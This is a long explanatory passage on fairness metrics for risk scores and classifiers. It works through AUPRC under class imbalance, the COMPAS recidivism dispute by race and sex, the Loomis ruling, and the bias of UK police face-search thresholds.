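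Unlike the AUC, the AUPRC depends on the base rate. A useless score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate and an AUC of 0.5 at any base rate. In the normal model, the AUC is 0.86 in both groups, but the AUPRC is about 0.74 in A and 0.48 in B. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a score whose AUPRC is 0.918 when half the people have the condition and 0.463 when 5% do. Hall and colleagues found that differences between groups in the share of positive photographs could reverse which group an image classifier appeared to serve better.

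Neither area depends on the threshold in use, either. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave the AUC and AUPRC unchanged, but surgeons using the 10% threshold would then recommend advanced surgery to nobody.

Choosing between models by AUPRC can harm the group with the lower base rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas as

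AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[FPR(t) / share flagged at t],

where p is the base rate and E averages over thresholds t set at the scores of people with the condition. Dividing by the share flagged gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where the rule flags few people. Suppose that two people next to each other in the ranking are in the wrong order. Swapping them raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises the AUPRC more if their scores are high. High scores come mostly from the group with the higher base rate, so improvements there pay more. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated in the other group, then as that group's base rate approaches zero, the most rewarding swap is almost certain to be between two members of the higher group.

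In a test on simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, correcting the 50 mistakes whose correction raised AUPRC most favoured the 5% group, while choosing the 50 by AUC helped both groups about equally. A second simulation repeatedly tried 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best. Choosing the best by AUPRC lowered the AUC of the 1% group, but each group had 100 people, so the 1% group had only about one member with the condition.

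The evidence from real data is milder. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four data sets covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups' base rates were close, the results were mixed. The larger the difference in base rates, the more strongly a high overall AUPRC was associated with an advantage for the group with the higher base rate (rank correlation 0.905 across the eight comparisons). They still recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not at stake, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

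Some alternatives remove the base rate. One is precision gain, which Sutariya and Petersen include in their toolbox:

precision gain = (precision − p) / [(1 − p) × precision].

Substituting the formula for precision reduces this to 1 − FPR/TPR, which is 0.93 in both A and B at a threshold of 2. This value shows that the score works equally well in both groups but, unlike precision, doesn't show that 40% of the flags in B are wrong.

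Other methods measure how well a model ranks people. An AUC calculated within one group leaves out how its members rank against everyone else, although a single threshold applies to all of them. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues propose a group-level AUC that uses every pair with at least one member in the group. They tested it in 2026 on PREVENT, an equation for the risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of 166,088 American patients. The group-level AUC was lower than the ordinary one for Asian patients (0.71 against 0.79) and slightly higher for Black and white patients (0.79 against 0.77). For patients with public insurance, it was much higher (0.83 against 0.68), but a version that accounts for the timing of events was lower (0.63 against 0.68). An auditor's conclusion about a group can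 therefore depend on which version they use.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, suggest that analysts state how they think the groups differ and add comparisons that adjust for those differences. In the earlier example, precision at a threshold of 0.5 was 78% in group E and 66% in group F. If an analyst weights the flagged people in F so that three fifths of them score 0.9, as in E, precision in F becomes 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%. The adjustment removes the whole gap, but an official deciding how much to trust a flag in F still needs the unweighted 66%.

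## Recidivism scores by race and by sex

Much of the debate about precision and error rates goes back to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016. It compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Flagged defendants were later arrested at about the same rate across races, although error rates differed greatly by race. Men and women had similar error rates, but flagged women were much less likely than flagged men to be arrested later.

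### COMPAS in Broward County

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and keeps its formula secret. Most people booked into jail in Broward County answered its questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending and one for the risk of violent reoffending. Critics have said COMPAS uses 137 inputs, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

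ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, because the county used the scores mainly for decisions about pretrial release, and collected their criminal records up to April 1, 2016. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The main comparison covers 7,214 people.

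Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to its guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores, so ProPublica counted everyone who scored at least 5 as flagged. The results come from one county more than a decade ago, and today's tools may behave differently.

| Threshold 5 | Black defendants | White defendants |
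|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders without a flag) | 28% | 48% |
| Unflagged people who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

### The dispute of 2016

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders not to have been flagged. Chouldechova illustrates the possible effect with a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were 12 months and the minimum were zero, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants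 who did not.

Northpointe replied that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong measures. It argued that a flag, or the lack of one, should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for both races, and that COMPAS met this standard. This was nearly right for precision, because the 4-point gap is at the edge of what chance could produce with this many flags. The 6-point gap among unflagged people is harder to attribute to chance. COMPAS therefore fell somewhat short of predictive parity as Benger and Ligett define it, which requires equality between the races among both flagged and unflagged people.

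Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova pointed out that precision and error rates can't both be equal across two groups with base rates of 51% and 39%.

Northpointe also claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that COMPAS had about the same AUC for each race. ProPublica's own measure of ranking was also similar across races, at 62.5% for white and 62.3% for Black defendants. These figures don't measure how defendants of one race rank against those of the other, which Kallus and Zhou (2019) examined in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. They fitted their own model to the COMPAS data, and its AUC was 0.74 for Black and 0.70 for white defendants. When they paired a white defendant who did not reoffend with a Black defendant who did, the white defendant had the lower risk score in 81% of pairs. When they paired a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant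 who did, the Black defendant had the lower score in only 60%.

### Precision along the ten points

The gap in precision between Black and white defendants is 12 points at a threshold of 1, which flags everybody, and 4 points at a threshold of 5. Chouldechova found that precision was about equal for the two races at every threshold from 5 to 10.

The gap closed because the score was roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, but the differences were small enough for Chouldechova to call the score approximately well calibrated. In the normal model, with the same risk threshold for both groups, the gap shrank from 14 points to half a point as the threshold rose, and the gap in COMPAS shrank in a similar way.

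The base-rate odds of recidivism were 1.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants. But a flag at a threshold of 5 multiplied the odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by only 1.61 for Black defendants, which offset most of the difference. If a flag had multiplied the odds by 1.61 in both groups, precision would have been 63% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants. The score ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, as measured by AUC. The multipliers differed because Black defendants' scores were spread evenly across the ten points, while white defendants' scores bunched at the low end, so a threshold of 5 picked out a smaller and more extreme part of the white group.

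Some critics thought a threshold of 5 was too low. If only scores of 8 or more count as a flag, the false positive rates fall to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Since precision is about equal at that threshold, Black reoffenders must have been about twice as likely as white reoffenders to be flagged.

Chouldechova doubts that such a high threshold suits the purpose. Researchers have estimated that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Even a ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone with a risk of at least 28%. Among defendants who scored below 5, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so on this view a threshold of 5 may already be too high.

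The score for violent reoffending was much less precise, because the outcome is rarer. In ProPublica's counts, the base rate was 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants. At a threshold of 5, precision was 21% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants, at 38% against 18%.

### Doubts about the data, and later analyses

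Arrests are a faulty record of crime, which affects every figure above. The Broward data also contain matching errors. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and 3.75% of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases.

A larger problem is that ProPublica selected people for its two-year files inconsistently. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended its samples and explained that, wherever a method could not account for time, the analysis included only people with two years of records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how those files were built. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The files left such people out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, which inflates the base rate.

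This error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it inflates precision. If the true base rate was 36% rather than the 45% in the files, overall precision at a threshold of 5 was about 52%, not 61%. If the error inflated the base-rate odds by the same factor for both races, precision was about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants. Northpointe's claim that precision was nearly equal would still hold, but about half of the flags would have been wrong.

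Researchers also disagree about what is in the formula. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to score at least 5, even with the same age, sex, earlier crimes and later record. This does not show that the formula uses race, because the estimate depends on how the analyst assumes age and criminal history affect the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to infer parts of the formula from public data and contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about it. It also suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Such mistakes can greatly harm a defendant, but the precision figures already reflect them because those figures are calculated from the scores the county received.

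More recent work has used other data and models. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (November 2025), Joshi tested whether gaps between races could be due to chance. He trained four standard models on data from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. He split the data into 250 parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other 249.

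Among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly predicted reoffending for Black people more often than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant for all four models. The gap is in the same direction as the 21-point gap in Broward County but much smaller. The precision results are hard to use because Joshi reports gaps of 1 to 5 points but gives identical figures for two different definitions, one for people predicted to reoffend and one for people predicted not to. The method also makes statistical significance easy to reach, because any two of the 250 models share more than 99% of their training data and are far from independent.

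### Men and women

Splitting the same 7,214 people by sex reverses the pattern. *Fairness by Gender*, a lesson in the online course Elements of Data Science, gives the counts at the same threshold of 5.

| Threshold 5 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,819 | 1,395 |
| Base rate | 47% | 36% |
| Share flagged | 47% | 42% |
| Precision | 64% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders without a flag) | 37% | 39% |
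| Unflagged people who reoffended | 33% | 24% |

COMPAS treated the sexes equally by ProPublica's standard, since its error rates were almost the same for both, but it failed Northpointe's standard because almost half of the flags on women were wrong, compared with just over a third of those on men. The base-rate odds were 1.6 times as high for men as for women, the same ratio as between Black and white defendants. Unlike in the comparison by race, a flag multiplied the odds by about the same factor, 1.9, for both groups, so nothing offset the gap in base rates. Men and women in Broward County resemble groups A and B of the normal model, which have the same true and false positive rates at every threshold.

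The difference between women and men is present in the scores before anyone sets a threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted reoffending at each score and found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. The base rates alone nearly predict the gap at 7. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, and dividing those odds by 1.6, the ratio of men's overall odds of reoffending to women's, gives a chance of 48%.

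In many places women reoffend less often than men of the same age with similar criminal records and drug use. A score that uses those facts but ignores sex gives such men and women the same number. If most of the people whose data were used to build the score are men, as 81% of the Broward defendants were, that number will be close to the men's risk and too high for the women.

A judge who detains everyone scoring 7 or more would therefore hold women who are no more dangerous than men who go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a county that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. They regard decisions based only on the sex-blind score as discrimination against women. They add that some judges already mentally discount women's scores, though the evidence is anecdotal.

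ProPublica had also noticed the problem. It estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. It warned that officials might overlook this difference. Northpointe offered a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. According to Research Outreach's account of Melissa Hamilton's study of the same defendants, a validation study had shown as early as 2010 that men reoffended at far higher rates.

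The same contrast appears in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people. According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, among people with the same score, Black and white people are equally likely to be rearrested, but men and women are not.

A sex-specific tool estimates risk separately for men and women, so that a score stands for the same risk in both. In Broward County this would mean lowering women's scores by about two points, but it would not equalise precision. Elements of Data Science calculated the thresholds that would give each sex the precision of all defendants together, 61%. With interpolation between whole scores, these are about 4.4 for men and 7.8 for women, more than three points apart. The gap exceeds two points because of infra-marginality. Flagged women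 are less often at very high risk than flagged men, so the women's threshold has to be higher than the point of equal risk. These thresholds would wrongly flag 39% of men and 9% of women who do not reoffend, and would miss 31% of men and 74% of women who do.

### The Wisconsin ruling

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in a risk score. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A COMPAS assessment in his sentencing report rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

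Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula and because the score described groups of offenders instead of him. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed that the formula treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that everyone took the same assessment and that the software then compared each person with a "norming" group of the same sex.

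Those two methods can have opposite effects. If norming ranks people within their own sex, the riskiest tenth of women and the riskiest tenth of men both score 10, even though a smaller share of those women reoffend. In the normal model, flagging the top 11% of each group gives a precision of 85% in A and 45% in B, whereas a single raw threshold of 2 gives 85% and 60%. Ranking women only against women therefore makes scores less comparable between the sexes, unless someone also converts the ranks into probabilities or sets a different threshold for women.

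The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not settle which account was right. Both sides seemed to accept that men reoffend more often on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. It held that the tool's use of sex "promotes accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system", including defendants. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing.

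Loomis had cited *Craig v. Boren*, in which the US Supreme Court in 1976 struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Oklahoma had defended the law with statistics about young men and drinking. But *Craig* rested on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, and Loomis had made no claim under that clause, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not rule on equal protection.

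The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the score. Wisconsin judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings. One is that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and another is that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The opinion cites ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier, and notes that Northpointe disputed it. The required warnings do not include the precision of a high score for men or for women.

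## Police face searches at one threshold

COMPAS had almost the same error rates for men and women in Broward County, but its flags on women were wrong more often because fewer women reoffended. British police searches for suspects' faces show a different cause of unequal precision. In a laboratory test, the software suggested wrong people far more often for pictures of Black women than of white women at the same threshold. Its suggestions are therefore less reliable for Black women even when base rates are equal, and the difference is greatest when few of the people police search for are in the database.

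### How a search works

Police often have a picture of a suspect from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media, but no name. A trained operator can use software to compare the face with the custody images in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces across the UK share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests of the software, the database has about 19 million of these images, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

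The software scores custody images for their similarity to the searched face and returns the most similar ones as candidates. A match threshold excludes images with lower scores. Without one, every search returns candidates, even if police have never detained the person in the picture. An operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who has to review it and look for other evidence.

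The usual measures apply if each search counts as one case and a flag means that the search returned at least one candidate:

- The base rate is the share of searched faces that are in the database.
- The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right image.
- The false positive rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return anyone.
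- Precision is the share of searches with a candidate in which the right person is on the list.

The base rate here depends on whose pictures police submit and whom they have detained before, so it isn't the share of a group that commits crimes. If police have detained a larger share of one group, its suspects are more likely to be in the database, which raises precision for that group.

The base rate is hard to measure because when a search finds nobody, either the person was not in the database or the software missed them. A joint review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2%, and 24 of those matches came from a separate database of child abuse images. The true base rate was probably higher, since the software can miss a match when the picture is poor.

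A wrong candidate harms the person whose custody image happens to resemble the suspect and who may now come under investigation, not the person in the picture.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

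The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets under 18 or came from agencies for actors and extras. They posed for custody-style portraits and for pictures on a phone and a digital camera, and all but one also took selfies. The database contained about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (Asian, Black or white). In 3,513 searches the database also contained a custody-style portrait of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

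Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the correct image first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches that had one to find, and it was almost perfect in every group. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Searched face | True positive rate at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 100.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
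| Asian men | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 99.7% | 99.4% | 90.1% | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 99.9% | 98.9% | 83.0% | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 99.5% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the true positive rates are within a percentage point of each other, but the false positive rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. An audit by ethnicity alone would have given a rate of 5.5% for Black people, hiding the difference between Black women and Black men. The false positive rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

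These estimates are rough because the searches came from only 401 people, 60 of them Black women, and a volunteer with a lookalike in the database can cause several false positives. The standard error for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Ratios between groups are even less certain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary, repeats a claim by the campaign group Liberty that the software is 100 times more likely, at certain settings, to produce a false positive for Asian faces than for white ones. The laboratory's figures at 0.8 are 4.0% and 0.04%. The 0.04% probably represents a single search, in which case one more false positive would have halved the ratio. But the gap itself is very unlikely to be due to chance.

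### Precision for each group

The laboratory published error rates but not precision, which also depends on the base rate. The precision figures here come from applying Bayes' rule to those error rates at two assumed base rates.

Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and 100 of them are in the database. The software finds 99 of the 100, but it also returns candidates for 89 of the 900 who are not in the database. Of the 188 searches that return a candidate, only 99 return the right person, so precision is 53%. If police search for 1,000 white women, 100 of whom are in the database, the software again finds 99 but returns candidates for only about one of the other 900, so precision is 99%.

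| Searched face | Threshold 0.8, half in database | Threshold 0.8, a tenth in database | Threshold 0.7, half in database | Threshold 0.7, a tenth in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 97% | 79% | 68% | 19% |
| Asian men | 95% | 68% | 72% | 22% |
| Black women | 91% | 53% | 58% | 13% |
| Black men | 99.6% | 96% | 79% | 29% |
| White women | 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 43% |
| White men | 100% | 100% | 92% | 57% |

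The calculation ignores wrong candidates in searches that also return the right person, though an officer would still have to deal with them. If these searches produced a wrong candidate as often as other searches do, and never more than one, the share of right candidates among all candidates for Black women at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 91% to 83%, or from 53% to 50%.

Each column of the table assumes the same base rate for every group, so differences within a column come from the error rates, almost entirely the false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.8, a returned candidate multiplies the odds that the person is in the database by about 10 for Black women and by nearly 1,000 for white women. Black women are like group C in the normal model, whose members without the condition scored too high. If a tenth of the white women police searched for were in the database, about nine tenths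 of the Black women they searched for would have to be in it for the two groups to have equal precision.

A low base rate widens the gap in precision. At a threshold of 0.8, the gap between white and Black women is 9 points if half of the searched faces are in the database and 46 points if a tenth are. If only 2% are, as in the Scottish count of matches, precision is 95% for white women and 17% for Black women. Because of sampling error, the false positive rate for Black women could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. At a base rate of a tenth, that range would put their precision between about 42% and 70%, still far below the figure for white women.

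### From the test to the real database

The real database is about a hundred times the size of the test database and has a different mix of people. A bigger database contains more people who happen to look like the suspect, so false positive rates at any given threshold are likely to be higher than in the test.

The increase would probably be uneven. If the 19 million custody images follow the arrest figures that the laboratory used for another calculation, about 13 million show white men and about 190,000 show Black women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the searched face. The number of potential lookalikes would therefore grow about sixfold for Black women and far more for white men, which could narrow the gap between them. The test shows that the algorithm treats groups unequally when each has the same number of images, but it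 cannot establish the precision that police get in practice.

Image quality is another difference. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but a frame from a security camera may be much worse. The laboratory notes that scores change with image quality and that police might have to adjust the threshold.

The laboratory also estimated which people would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for faces in proportion to arrests. Its figures cover searches for people who are not in the database.

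| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates, no threshold | Share of top wrong candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The threshold reduces the number of wrong candidates in every group, though unequally, because only 13% of these searches now return anyone. Out of 1,000 searches, the number with a white man as the top wrong candidate falls from 470 to about 38, and the number with a Black woman falls from 40 to about 12. A threshold can make a system fairer in absolute numbers while increasing one group's share of the remaining errors.

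### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). The results were not published until December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only a week before publication, and in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) it said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier.

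*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council heard about the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed its decision the following month. Its documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" from the higher threshold.

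Whether this was a real loss depends on how many of the missing results were right, which the fall in the number of results doesn't show. If every result at the higher threshold was right, the same 14 searches in every 100 would also have returned the right person at the lower threshold. Between 14 and 56 of the 56 results at the lower threshold would then have been right, giving a precision between 25% and 100%.

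In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the overall false positive rate from 32.6% to 2.7%, while the true positive rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%. If police pictures scored like the volunteers' photographs, nearly all of the results the forces complained of losing showed the wrong person. But true matches also score lower when pictures are blurred or badly lit, so the higher threshold could have removed many good leads. The forces could have settled this by recording how many candidates at each threshold turned out to be the right person.

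Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if users accept racial and gender bias. The laboratory's results suggest that the choice is less stark, at least for good pictures. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a true positive rate of 98.0%. If a tenth of the searched faces were in the database, precision for Black women would be about 90%, compared with 53% at a threshold of 0.8.

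At a threshold of 0.9, the test produced no false positives, so measured precision was 100% in every group. But the software found only 83.0% of the Black men in the database, compared with 90.5% of white men and 99.0% of Asian men. It missed about 1 in 6 Black men, up from about 1 in 90 at 0.8. This unequal miss rate matters to crime victims and, because police also use the system to identify missing people, to some of the people in the pictures. Zero false positives in 3,914 searches is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.1%. At the current volume of searches, that rate would mean up to about 20 wrong results a month, before any allowance for the larger database.

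Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The Home Office did say that, when a true match exists, the algorithm finds it in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the test, the overall true positive rate was 97.4% at 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the official figure comes from this test, the police threshold was no higher than about 0.8, and the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. At 0.75, that rate was 38.5%. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

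### The replacement algorithm

Cognitec replied that the police were using old software. Its marketing manager, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, said that later versions are more accurate and have much less bias. The test used version 5.5, and the current version was 5.9.

The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Biometric Update's article *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones in any group. Idemia's score scale is unrelated to Cognitec's, so these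 thresholds can't be compared with 0.8 or 0.9.

A range of thresholds with no errors is much better than the old algorithm's results, because Cognitec's software could eliminate its false positives only by missing 8% of true matches. If real pictures give similar results, police could avoid the choice they faced in 2024. However, the laboratory used similar data in both tests, and good photographs of volunteers are easier to match than frames from a security camera.

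The result also holds only inside that range. In a March 2026 letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police had to stay at the unbiased settings or could choose others, and whether they were still using the old algorithm outside the pilot. In February, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2026), in *Biometrics*, had told Parliament that operational tests of the new algorithm would take place "in the coming months".

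### The inspection and the planned law

The Home Office has relied mainly on human review to protect people from wrong matches. The laboratory did not test how well this review works. Operators raise precision when they reject wrong candidates, but the wrong candidates above a high threshold look most like the suspect and are the hardest to reject by eye.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises a November 2026 report on this practice by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, which also covers the National Crime Agency. Police carried out 291,341 searches of existing images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough checks. Police did not always record their searches, and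 forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. If the laboratory's error rates at a threshold of 0.8 applied, about three quarters of the searched faces would have to be in the database, but the 14% figure for 2024 suggests a much lower share or much worse pictures. A lower threshold or the larger database could also explain the 74%, in which case many of the possible matches were wrong. The records needed to settle this are missing. Keeping images too long also leaves people in the database who should no longer be at risk of a false match.

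The number of people harmed by wrong matches is also uncertain. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that Liberty had since told it of alleged wrongful arrests of ethnic minority men after facial recognition errors, including one after the laboratory's report came out. The committee asked the Home Secretary how many such cases there were and how the government tracks them.

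On 4 November 2026 the government set out its plans for a new law. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would give the bodies that use facial recognition specific powers and duties, and create an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. The government intends the law to cover other public bodies as well as the police.

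William Webster, who holds one of the existing posts, welcomed the plans on 17 November. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) also lists questions they leave open, including how national technical and operational standards will emerge, who will judge whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. A national standard could set the match threshold, require forces to publish it, and make them record whether each candidate was the right person.

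## Whether unequal precision is unfair

The police face-search software was much less reliable for Black women than for white women at a match threshold of 0.8, and COMPAS flags were less reliable for women than for men. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on what fairness requires to be equal across groups. Some writers want a flag to be equally reliable whoever receives it. Others want operators to treat people of equal risk alike and accept whatever precision results. Still others want people without the condition being flagged to face the same chance of a flag in every group.

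In the normal model, the same rule is fair by some of these standards and unfair by others. Groups A and B have base rates of 30% and 10%. Suppose the operator flags everyone whose risk is at least 74%.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a person exactly at the threshold | 74% | 74% |
| Precision | 85% | 83% |
| True positive rate | 31% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The operator treats people with equal risk alike, and precision is almost equal in the two groups. But the rule flags 31% of people with the condition in A and only 8% in B, and people without the condition are 12 times as likely to be flagged in A as in B.

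### Why the standards conflict

The conflict follows from the identity that Chouldechova obtained by rearranging the formula for precision:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as their base-rate odds, which is 3.9 for A and B. The only exceptions are a rule that finds no true cases and a rule that never flags anyone wrongly, whose false positive rate is zero at any base rate.

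Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with the condition have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the condition have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction. To see why, write y for the average score of people with the condition and x for the average score of the others. A calibrated score averages p over the whole group, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

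x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

When scores are calibrated and two groups have different base rates, the groups can have the same average score among people with the condition and the same average among people without it only if prediction is perfect, with averages of 1 and 0. Groups E and F have calibrated scores and base rates of 44% and 21%. People with the condition average 0.73 in E and 0.46 in F, and people without it average 0.21 in E and 0.14 in F.

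Some operators also want to flag the same share of each group. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows that equal flagging rates and equal precision can coexist only if the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. Since A's base rate is three times B's, the rule would have to find three times as large a share of the true cases in B as in A.

### How much of the conflict survives in practice

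An operator might accept small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some conflict remains, because a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem doesn't establish how close is close enough, but Chouldechova's identity gives a rough idea of the sizes involved.

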